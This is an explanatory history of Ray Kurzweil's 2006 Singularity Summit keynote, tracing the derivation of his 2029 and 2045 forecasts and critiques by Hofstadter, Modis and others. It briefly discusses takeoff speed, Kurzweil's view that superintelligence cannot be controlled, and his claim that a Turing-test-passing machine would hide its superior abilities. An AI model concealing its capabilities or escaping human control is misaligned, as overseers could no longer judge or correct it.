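# Ray Kurzweil's 2006 Singularity Summit Keynote and Its Forecasts for 2029 and 2045

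## The 2006 summit and the predictions that came before it

On Saturday 13 May 2006 the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote address at the Singularity Summit, a free one-day conference in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. Kurzweil had made his name with a reading machine for the blind and with electronic keyboards, and had since written books forecasting the course of computing. In his talk, "The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?", he argued that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 because computing power was growing exponentially. He predicted that a far larger transformation, which he calls the singularity, would come in the 2040s.

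Neither forecast was new in 2006. The talk is still worth attention because it gave a large audience two checkable dates, with sceptics on the same programme, and because the first date is now close. It also opened a series of annual summits. *Singularity Summit*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's archive page, lists talks from the summits up to 2012.

### What "singularity" means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero. In physics, it is the infinitely dense centre of a black hole. Kurzweil uses the word as a metaphor. His definition appeared in a press release for the summit, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky forwarded to a mailing list a month beforehand (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006): a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms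 human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil added that he does not expect the rate of change to become infinite, since exponential growth never does. The metaphor refers to the inability of present-day minds to grasp what lies ahead. He thinks people will still cope, because they will expand their minds along the way by connecting their brains to computers.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described something narrower and more abrupt. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it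 could happen. Computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; the link between person and machine might become so close that the user counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the brain itself. But for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the first such mind appeared. Vinge (2010) kept to the same range of years in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk.

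Vinge took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, so his date had passed by the time Kurzweil spoke.

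These ideas often share one name, but their differences matter when checking a forecast. Good described a causal loop that starts only once a machine outdoes its designers. Vinge's singularity is the break in human affairs that follows. Kurzweil's needs no such trigger because, on his account, the acceleration is already under way, and his timetable leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 is only a year after Kurzweil's 2029, but Vinge was predicting superhuman intelligence and Kurzweil a machine that could pass for a person.

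The printed programme for the Stanford audience described roughly Vinge's idea of the singularity, while the talk presented Kurzweil's. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee's report, quotes the programme, which defined the singularity as a hypothesised "event horizon" past which present models of the future are no longer reliable. The programme based the hypothesis on superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

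Kurzweil's title refers to a related dispute over whether AI would move from the human level to a vastly superhuman one gradually (a soft takeoff) or suddenly (a hard takeoff). Good's loop would produce a hard takeoff if each round of redesign were quick. The difference matters for safety because a gradual transition would give people time to notice and correct mistakes.

### Where 2029 and 2045 came from

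In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil settled on 2029 as the year a machine would pass the Turing test. He said in an interview for Worth's *The Evolution Revolution* that his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, published about a decade earlier, gave a range around that year. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine. Turing left the procedure vague. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, Kurzweil said that fifteen minutes of conversation would be too short and that a valid test should last hours, with a judge who knows what computers can and cannot do. He and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had long before agreed on similarly demanding rules for a bet.

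Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 have included other claims too. In March 1999, as the book came out, he told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Human' machines*, that by 2029 people would be able to scan a brain, record every detail relevant to its processing and re-create those processes in a computer. This is a forecast of uploading, or copying a person's mind from brain to machine, which he expected to be routine by 2040. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* gives the 1999 prediction as computers matching human intelligence in every domain. Passing as human in conversation, matching people at everything and copying a brain differ greatly in difficulty, and one could be achieved without the others. Kurzweil treats the first two as nearly equivalent. In his 2024 book, he argues that a machine that passes a valid test must have mastered language and common sense as people have them, and that by then it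 would have to hide how far it surpasses them elsewhere, for instance by not solving every mathematics problem instantly.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) repeated the 2029 forecast and added a date for the singularity, 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, found that the 2045 date comes largely from extrapolating hardware, together with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. In the summit's press release, Kurzweil kept 2029 for the Turing test but gave only a decade, the 2040s, for when civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent".

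Both dates depend on how quickly price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, doubles. In 2024, Kurzweil estimated that it doubled about every sixteen months and that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as when the 2005 book appeared. The two figures are consistent, since an 11,200-fold increase takes about thirteen and a half doublings, or eighteen years at sixteen months each. Kurzweil attributes the trend to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools makes the next one easier to design.

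### The "Spiritual Robots" symposium of 2000

Kurzweil had already defended his forecasts at Stanford six years before the summit. On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, ran a free public symposium there called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Two books from 1999 prompted it, one by Kurzweil and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had independently reached similar conclusions. In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list. It said that the books were "not the works of crackpots" and that leading newspapers had often reviewed them favourably, but it also called their scenarios "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking". Hofstadter wanted specialists to say in public whether the scenarios were credible.

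Moravec agreed with Kurzweil about the timing but not the method. In organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he described Kurzweil's favoured approach as reverse-engineering the brain, perhaps down to simulated neurons. Moravec preferred to start with useful robots, first a vacuum cleaner that maps the house, and let a growing industry improve them. He compared the successive stages to a lizard and then a mouse, with a fourth generation able to reason abstractly. He expected this to take thirty or forty years.

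John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, was much more doubtful. According to an attendee's account on the blog Gondwanaland (2000), Holland compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which had made little progress despite five decades and billions in government spending because the theory was not good enough. John Koza, who had invented genetic programming (breeding programs by selection), focused on the amount of computation required. His programs had needed about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, or months on ordinary computers, to learn something comparable to one second of brain activity. Kurzweil made the good point that once a program has learned a skill, anyone can copy it, so the learning doesn't have to be repeated. His argument about software was weaker. He claimed that something like Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, applied to software as well, but when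 Holland asked why, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

The speakers also argued that afternoon about danger. Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, wanted scientists to give up certain technologies before someone used them to make a plague, and Moravec and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle opposed him. Hofstadter had invited nobody who held that intelligence requires a biological brain, and the speakers largely accepted that machines could think. They debated when it would happen and what the risks would be.

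Kurzweil has often told interviewers how experts at Stanford received his 2029 date for human-level AI, but the details vary. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the university held an international conference of AI experts in 1999 and polled them; their average estimate was a hundred years, and 20% said never. In Worth, he said the consensus was hundreds of years and 25% said never. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page of his recent statements, he dates the conference to 2000 and says about 80% of the several hundred experts thought human-level AI was possible but a century away. On the radio programme Science Friday, he said that none of about a thousand people expected it within thirty years.

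Kurzweil is presumably remembering Hofstadter's symposium, an afternoon event open to the public with nine people on the platform. Neither the announcement nor the Gondwanaland account mentions a poll, and Moravec's estimate of thirty or forty years was close to Kurzweil's own. Kurzweil is probably right that most experts thought his forecast was far too early, but the percentages are not reliable as survey data. TIME names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural networks, among those who expected a longer wait.

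### The summit itself

An online listing by michaelroyames (2006) put the auditorium's capacity at about 1,800. Admission was free with a reservation, and there was a waiting list. A comment under the listing mentions an offer of seats to the first 200 people on the waiting list who replied. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, moderated with Tyler Emerson, executive director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in Palo Alto. Kurzweil spoke first and Hofstadter second.

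The press release that Yudkowsky forwarded set a question for most of the speakers, and MIRI lists the titles they spoke under.

| Speaker | Question in the press release | Title of the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Will the takeoff be soft or hard, and how will humans stay in control? | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? |
| Douglas Hofstadter | How likely is it that a network of superminds will eclipse or absorb us within decades? | Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario |
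| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Will superintelligence reduce threats to human survival? | Artificial Intelligence and existential risks |
| Sebastian Thrun, head of Stanford's AI laboratory | How does AI compare with human skill, judging by a recent race of driverless cars? | Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars |
| Cory Doctorow, novelist | Will technology serve us or control us? | Singularity or Dark Age? |
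| K. Eric Drexler, nanotechnologist | Will manufacturing at the nanoscale feed on itself and speed up change? | Productive Nanosystems: Toward a Super-Exponential Threshold in Physical Technology |
| Max More, futurist | Will emotional and ethical intelligence keep pace with cognitive ability? | Cognitive and Emotional Singularities: Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom? |
| Christine Peterson, nanotechnologist | How can humanity and the biosphere come through safely? | Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity |
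| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute | How can we shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit? | The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion |
| John Smart, futurist | None | Searching for the Big Picture: Systems Theories of Accelerating Change |
| Bill McKibben, author | None | Being good enough |

McKibben was due to appear from Maine as a life-size 3D image. The release also announced the investor Steve Jurvetson, but MIRI lists no talk by him that year.

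Accounts of who organised the summit conflict. The press release names Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which had also helped sponsor the 2000 symposium, as the host. It lists six co-sponsors: the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, the design studio MINE, the Stanford Transhumanist Association and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. The life-extension blog Fight Aging! called the Institute the principal driving force in its post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. In a reply included in the post, Emerson said this was "partially accurate" but that the summit "isn't an SIAI event", because it was a Stanford event that the Institute co-sponsored. Doctorow, in Boing Boing (2007), called it "Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Summit". MIRI, as the Institute is now called, names itself, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders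 of the conference.

MIRI's account fits the series as a whole better than it fits the first meeting. Stanford was formally in charge in 2006, though the Institute helped announce the summit, supplied a moderator and a speaker, and later put the recordings online. The sponsors also included organisations belonging to the keynote speaker and one of the moderators.

The Institute was less confident than Kurzweil about the outcome. It worked on Good's intelligence explosion and on whether anyone could make one safe. In the comments under the Fight Aging! post, Emerson wrote that he was not confident of a good outcome. Yudkowsky said in the San Francisco Chronicle's preview of the summit, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced in part, that the result could be very good, or "very, very bad if we get it wrong".

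## The keynote's argument, step by step

Kurzweil's case for 2029 rested on progress in brain science as well as in computing. The written accounts of his keynote are brief. Dick Lepre, who attended, summarized it on Daily Kos: brain scanning would reveal how the brain works within about twenty years, and processors, AI theory and software would keep improving. The live reports in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* add that by 2020, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, and that within fifteen years life expectancy would be rising by a year every year. The attendee who wrote for Science and Reason ranked Kurzweil among the most rigorous speakers but couldn't see much science in the ideas.

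None of these accounts mentions 2045. CNN Money's *Readying a radical business plan* quotes Kurzweil as saying that machines would surpass human intelligence "within a few decades", but the quotation repeats the abstract of Kurzweil's (2001) essay almost word for word, so it is poor evidence of what he said on stage. *The Year Was 2006* presents the press release's sentence about the 2040s as part of the speech. He may still have named the year, since his book had done so and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* shows that he spoke again at the end of the day.

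Kurzweil gave much the same talk elsewhere in the months around the summit, and those versions supply the detail. The fullest is the Council on Foreign Relations' November 2005 transcript, *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005).

### Growth that outlasts each technology

Kurzweil's argument starts from the law of accelerating returns. He gave the Council an example of tools speeding up the design of better tools. Engineers designed the first computers with pen and paper and wired them with screwdrivers. By 2005, a team could design a new computer in weeks because software worked out twelve layers of the design.

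Any single technology eventually stops improving. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. Kurzweil argued that researchers respond to such a limit by developing a replacement, so computing as a whole keeps its pace. He counted five technologies since the American census of 1890: the census machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He said price-performance had grown faster than exponentially across all five. Its doubling time fell from three years in 1900 to two in the middle of the century and one by 2005.

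That yearly figure combines several improvements. A dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and ten million in 2002, so the number per dollar doubled about every eighteen months. Kurzweil got a doubling time of 1.1 years by also counting the transistors' rising speed, and one year by adding "other levels of innovation", which he didn't itemise.

Kurzweil often followed his claim of yearly doubling with a prediction that information technology would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. He made both claims to the Council and again, in consecutive sentences, to ACM Ubiquity (2006), a computing magazine. The claims are inconsistent as stated, because 25 yearly doublings give only about a 34-million-fold increase. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, which would mean one every ten months. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) gave the correct figure for yearly doubling,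 a billionfold increase in thirty years.

The 25-year version is coherent, but it works only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. If doublings kept speeding up as they did between 1950 and 2005 in Kurzweil's own history, the gain over 25 years would be a factor of about 700 million, which is roughly enough. However, his 2024 estimate of sixteen months per doubling suggests that the doubling time has not kept shrinking.

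Kurzweil also said the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of overall progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he derived this from a rate of major innovation that doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 20,460 years (ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times). A continuous sum gives about 14,800. With either method, this century's progress is about a thousand times the last century's, which is his main point.

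The unit is a bigger problem, since nobody can measure a "year of progress" independently. Kurzweil inferred the rate from the gaps between milestones in biological and technological history, and critics accused him of choosing milestones that fell on a straight line. He responded by plotting fourteen lists compiled by others, including Carl Sagan and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and found the same trend. This is a fair answer to the charge that he picked the points himself, but the lists may all include a larger share of recent events because people remember them better.

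Kurzweil argued that technology can be forecast decades ahead even though no one can say which company will succeed. He compared it to a gas, in which each molecule's path is unpredictable but the pressure and temperature of the whole follow simple laws. His best evidence was his own forecast in the mid-1980s, when he saw that the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, was doubling in size every year and predicted a worldwide network by the mid-1990s. The gas comparison is weaker because chipmakers, unlike molecules, plan around a shared forecast, the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which Kurzweil cited in support of his own dates. That planning may explain part of the smoothness of the trends he found.

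Sceptics often objected that exponential growth always ends, as it does when rabbits in Australia run out of foliage. Kurzweil agreed that physics limits computing but called the limits "not very limiting". By his estimate, one cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would be a hundred million times as powerful as a human brain. That leaves plenty of room for growth in principle, but it doesn't establish when anyone will manufacture such circuitry, or at what price. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006), a set of notes on a talk he gave to AI researchers two months after the summit, records him agreeing that one must check whether a proposed replacement technology is viable. He thought molecular computing had already passed that check.

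### Enough hardware for a brain

Kurzweil estimated that a computer would need 10<sup>16</sup> (10,000 trillion) calculations per second to do what all the regions of the brain do. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and that much computing power to cost $1,000 by 2020. According to Lepre, he thought conventional transistors would be enough, and that molecular computing would come later.

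Moravec's estimate was between a hundred and a thousand times lower than Kurzweil's. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall explained the difference in Hall (2006), *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, published weeks before the summit. Moravec assumed that programmers would write their own algorithms to do the brain's jobs, while Kurzweil assumed that they would have to imitate the brain in more detail. Even Kurzweil's figure leaves out the complicated behaviour inside individual neurons. Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated that simulating it would take 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second.

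On Hall's price curve, $1,000 buys one teraop in 2010 and a thousand times more each decade. That curve gives the following dates for the estimates.

| Estimate for one brain | Calculations per second | Year $1,000 buys it | Year $1 million buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, low end | 10<sup>13</sup> | 2013 | 2003 |
| Moravec, high end | 10<sup>14</sup> | 2017 | 2007 |
| Kurzweil, function of each region | 10<sup>16</sup> | 2023 | 2013 |
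| Kurzweil, detail inside neurons | 10<sup>19</sup> | 2033 | 2023 |

The estimates differ by a factor of a million, but the dates in each column are only twenty years apart. As long as exponential growth continues, even large errors about the brain change the forecast date relatively little. But the table also shows why hardware can't tell us when human-level AI will arrive. Hall pointed out that a good decision-maker would be worth at least a million dollars to a company, and by 2006 that sum already bought a computer within Moravec's range, but no one knew how to program it to do the job.

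### Software from the brain

Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected to get much of the software by reverse-engineering the brain. Chao and Aggarwal noted that he called the brain the ultimate source of the "templates of intelligence". Researchers would scan a region, build a mathematical model of it and test the model against human performance. They had done this with parts of the auditory system, and he said a simulation gave results similar to people's on hearing tests. Unlike uploading, this approach doesn't copy a particular person's mind. Kurzweil expected AI developers to combine the brain's methods with those that AI researchers had already invented.

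Kurzweil again based his timetable on doubling. He said that the resolution of brain scanning and the amount of data about the brain both doubled every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. By 2005 researchers had modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He called it conservative to expect models of the rest by the mid-2020s, which would leave a few years to build a machine that could pass the Turing test by 2029.

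The models he cited covered only small parts of brain regions. He often mentioned a simulation of the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons and handles skills such as catching a ball. According to Chao and Aggarwal, the simulation had a little over 10,000 neurons. Kurzweil put the number in a real cerebellum at fifty billion, about five million times as many. He would reply that the cerebellum repeats one simple circuit billions of times, so a small sample captures the design. That is reasonable for the cerebellum, but he described the cerebral cortex, which handles planning and most conscious thought, as the part of the brain that scientists understood least.

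Neuroscientists tended to expect a much longer wait. Kurzweil described a debate with one who needed eighteen months to model a single ion channel, a pore that lets charged particles into a nerve cell. The scientist multiplied this by the number of channels and branches left to model and estimated that the work would take about a century. Kurzweil thought the scientist was wrong to assume that the tools would never improve.

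His favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of a person's DNA in fifteen years. As Lepre recalled the keynote, the project was 1% complete halfway through that period. 1% is less than seven doublings from 100%, so if the amount of sequenced DNA doubles every year, the work finishes in about the fourteenth year. Kurzweil had given the Council slightly different figures, 2% after ten years, which would put the finish between the fifteenth and sixteenth years. Both versions fit a project that finished roughly on time.

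The example shows how badly a straight-line forecast can go wrong, but it is less helpful as a model for brain science. Geneticists knew from the start how many letters they had to read, so they could tell when they had read 1% of them. Nobody knows what fraction of the brain's workings scientists understand, and sharper scans may not increase that understanding proportionally. AI Impacts makes a related criticism of the book, that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so his argument doesn't establish that the software will be ready on time.

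Kurzweil had a better argument against those who thought the brain too complicated to understand. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and compression reduces it to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up at the time. Since the genome contains the instructions for building a brain, the brain's initial design can't be more complicated than that. An adult brain holds about a billion times as much information, but it gets the rest by growing and by learning from the world. Kurzweil considered the objection that cells need other machinery to read the genome, and judged that counting that machinery would not change the order of magnitude.

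The genome argument sets an upper limit on the size of the brain's design. The design could still be hard to find, because a short program can be very difficult to work out from its behaviour, and a machine with the right design would still have to learn what people learn. Hofstadter had raised a different worry, that human brains might fall just short of the intelligence needed to understand a human brain. Kurzweil answered that people don't have to hold the whole brain in mind at once, because they can build models out of smaller models and use computers to keep track of the details.

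### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil expected that once a machine matched people, it would quickly overtake them, because it would combine human pattern recognition with a computer's speed, memory and ease of copying. He called this stage only a precursor to the singularity, which he dated to 2045 because the machine intelligence created that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

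AI Impacts traced the calculation through the book. Kurzweil multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second for one brain by about ten billion people to get 10<sup>26</sup> for humanity. He expected that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and that $1,000 would buy about 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second in the early 2030s. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new computers would then provide about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>26</sup>, and one year's new computers would have a billion times humanity's capacity.

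The multiplication is right, but it assumes growth much faster than a doubling every year. If a year's new computers matched humanity in 2032, thirteen yearly doublings would put them about 8,000 times ahead in 2045. To be a billion times ahead by then, they would have to double every five months. The book also gives a higher figure for production in the early 2030s, up to 10<sup>29</sup>, which would require a doubling about every eight months. If doublings had kept speeding up as they did between 1950 and 2005, they would take seven to nine months in those years. The date is therefore consistent with Kurzweil's trends only near the top of his range. With yearly doubling, new computers would be a billion times ahead in about 2052 if production started at the top of the range, and in about 2062 if it started at the bottom.

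Kurzweil's choice of a billion is harder to defend than the multiplication. He dates the singularity to when machines exceed humanity by that factor, rather than to when they draw level in the early 2030s. According to AI Impacts, he did so because the earlier stage would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. The reviewers thought the billionfold mark might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. They also objected that he should have counted all the computers in use, not just those made in a year. This makes little difference because, if production at least doubles every year, the machines from all earlier years together number no more than the latest year's output.

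The calculation also treats computing capacity as if it were intelligence. The billionfold increase in operations per second measures only hardware, and Kurzweil himself had insisted that hardware was not enough.

### A soft takeoff

Chao and Aggarwal end their notes by saying that exponential growth is "soft but ultimately profoundly transformative", which amounts to Kurzweil's answer to the keynote's title. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge had already given Kurzweil's book as the example of a soft takeoff, adding that people might even disagree about when such a transition began and ended.

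On a smooth curve, no single day separates the old world from the new. Kurzweil did speak of a "knee" after which growth turns explosive, although an exponential curve has no such point. He also stressed that the machines were developing inside human civilisation, so they would not arrive like an alien invasion. Software already routed phone calls, flew and landed aircraft and detected credit-card fraud, and he expected it to take over more such work until it reached the human level.

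Yet Kurzweil also accepted Good's feedback loop, writing in *A singularity q + a* that machine intelligence would have access to its own design and would improve itself in ever faster cycles. This is hard to reconcile with a soft takeoff. He based his growth rates on a century in which people did the designing. Once machines can do that work, and anyone can copy them by the thousand, the old rate may be a poor guide to the new one. Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity that machine intelligence would double in power every year after reaching the human level, the same pace he gave for the years before.

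The press release had promised that Kurzweil would also discuss how humans could stay in control. In The Futurist, three months before the summit, he conceded that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". He hoped that people would merge with it. He expected the crucial advances in nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before human-level AI, and thought tiny robots in the bloodstream would then link brains to computers. By the 2030s, he predicted, most of a person's thinking would happen outside the biological brain, and he would still count the result as human. The plan depends on a soft takeoff, since people could hardly upgrade themselves fast enough to keep up with a hard one.

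## How Hofstadter and the other speakers answered

Hofstadter spoke straight after Kurzweil. According to Psybertron Asks' *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blogger's notes on the recording, he objected to the keynote's short timescales, its talk of immortality and its "hockey-sticks". He also worried that mainstream scientists were neither taking the core ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them. An attendee who wrote for Science and Reason thought Hofstadter's best point was the need for more rigorous discussion.

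Documenting the Coming Singularity (2010) quotes Hofstadter's complaint that the futurists at his own Stanford symposia "didn't confront their own ideas". He still found many of Kurzweil's ideas impressive.

An eyewitness wrote in *Short Attention Span Theater* that Hofstadter used original cartoons to argue against uploading minds to computers. The writer was less troubled by the idea and joked that regulators would insist on animal trials, so the first uploaded mind would probably be a primate's, perhaps a bonobo's.

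Hofstadter also thought Kurzweil's fear of death was affecting his judgement. In *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* (msg, 2008), a Hacker News thread, one reader called this criticism "spot on", while another replied that fearing death was perfectly rational. Such a motive is a reason to check a forecast carefully, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

### The missing knee

Hofstadter's best-remembered objection was a mathematical one to Kurzweil's claim that exponential curves have a "knee". Kurzweil often said that exponential growth starts slowly but, as he put it in The Futurist, "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". He had also told an audience at Microsoft that people often don't see exponential growth until a "knee point", according to the blog post *Kurzweil @ Microsoft* (2005). A Hacker News reader who was in the hall at Stanford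 recalled Hofstadter answering that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent knee moves when the axes are rescaled.

If a quantity doubles every year, after *t* years it has reached 2<sup>*t*</sup>. Magnifying the vertical scale by a factor *c* changes the plotted curve to *c* × 2<sup>*t*</sup>, which equals 2<sup>*t* + log<sub>2</sub> *c*</sup>. This is the same curve moved log<sub>2</sub> *c* years to the left. For a thousandfold magnification, log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 is 9.97, so the bend appears about ten years earlier. Shrinking the scale a thousandfold makes it appear about ten years later. If doubling takes sixteen months, as Kurzweil estimated in 2024, the shift is a little over thirteen years.

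Others had already noticed the problem. The physicist Theodore Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, drew the same exponential on four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson as saying that if you plot the data again five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years. A commenter under that post pointed out that an exponential does have a scale of its own, the doubling time. However, this measures how fast the curve rises and doesn't mark a point on it.

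On Hacker News, one reader answered that the knee is where the slope reaches 1. Another advised choosing units meaningful to you and keeping the knee they produce. Kurzweil had published a fuller version of this reply ten days before the summit, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but said that its effects become explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". When the ARPANET grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which looked identical on the curve but had far greater consequences.

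One human brain is a natural unit for Kurzweil's argument, and using it gives the knee a definite date. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, his estimate for one brain, at the start of 2020. If that amount then doubled every year, it would be rising at a rate of one brain a year by the middle of 2020, which is a slope of 1. Moravec's low estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> for a brain would put the knee in 2010, and 10<sup>19</sup>, Kurzweil's figure for the detail inside neurons, would put it in 2030. The reply therefore does identify a date when computing passes a level that may matter, but that date depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power.

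A threshold in computing power need not produce a threshold in ability, either. Princeton's CITP Blog plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing strength, and found that they rose almost in a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. The straight line depends on the Elo scale, though. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A steadily climbing rating therefore also means exponentially rising odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither curve has a knee where growth abruptly speeds up.

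Kurzweil replied to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had raised the same objection to the singularity itself. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly discussed Kurzweil's chart of the shrinking gaps between historical milestones. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended the chart's line, which put the singularity at the present day. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis is logarithmic. He said one can extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear.

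Kurzweil was right about the chart, and he agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event. But then his date of 2045 must also depend on a threshold, in his case the billionfold mark.

### Checking the data

Modis, who reviewed Kurzweil's book for *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, came closer to the scrutiny Hofstadter wanted. He had collected some of the book's data himself. Modis wrote that the fourteen lists of milestones Kurzweil had plotted to answer his critics came from Modis's own articles, and that two of them were not independent. One had reached him without dates, so he added them, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil also counted Modis's average of thirteen of the lists as a fifteenth source. This makes the agreement between the lists weaker evidence than it looks.

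Modis mainly argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, in which the growth rate depends on both how much growth has happened and how much room is left. Early on, an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that the two differ by only 15% when growth has reached 13% of its ceiling. Kurzweil argued that new technologies keep replacing old ones, but Modis replied that the whole succession follows a larger S-curve.

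In 2006, Modis used the histories of world population, American oil production and Moore's law to estimate that a trend grows less than a hundredfold after its "knee". This limit has proved too low for computing. Kurzweil's 2005 book placed the trend near its knee, and he estimated in 2024 that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when the book came out. Modis had shown that the position of the knee depends on the observer, so it was a poor basis for estimating the limit. Growth in computing must still level off at some point, but we can't tell where from the early part of the curve.

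### What the other speakers accepted

Most of the other speakers were less interested in Kurzweil's curves than in what would follow if he was right. Lepre wrote in his Daily Kos report that those who accepted the thesis were generally "less aggressive about the timeline".

K. Eric Drexler and John Smart were closest to Kurzweil on acceleration. Drexler's productive nanosystems would be molecular machinery that could make complex products, including better machinery. They would extend Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which tools help build better tools, from computing to physical goods. Lepre thought Smart was the only speaker with a comprehensive idea of what was happening, good and bad.

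Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom took superintelligence seriously without relying on Kurzweil's timetable. Yudkowsky started from Good's intelligence explosion, which doesn't require computing prices to fall at any particular rate. He spoke about the differences between such ideas at the 2007 summit, in a talk whose title in the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* refers to "Three Major Schools of Thought".

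Bostrom spoke about existential risk, the danger of an event that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The press release that Yudkowsky forwarded said superintelligence might reduce some risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If it did, delaying superintelligence would increase some dangers while reducing others.

Max More and Christine Peterson didn't assume the outcome would be good. More's question about ethical intelligence is a problem for Kurzweil's plan to merge with machines, because a person with a far more powerful mind might be no wiser or kinder.

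Cory Doctorow worried about who would be in control, a question that faster computers can't settle. He later used the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke name for the singularity, "The Rapture of the Nerds", on Boing Boing. Kelly compared the singularity to religion at greater length, saying that believers in it expect to become immortal if they can live until the right date.

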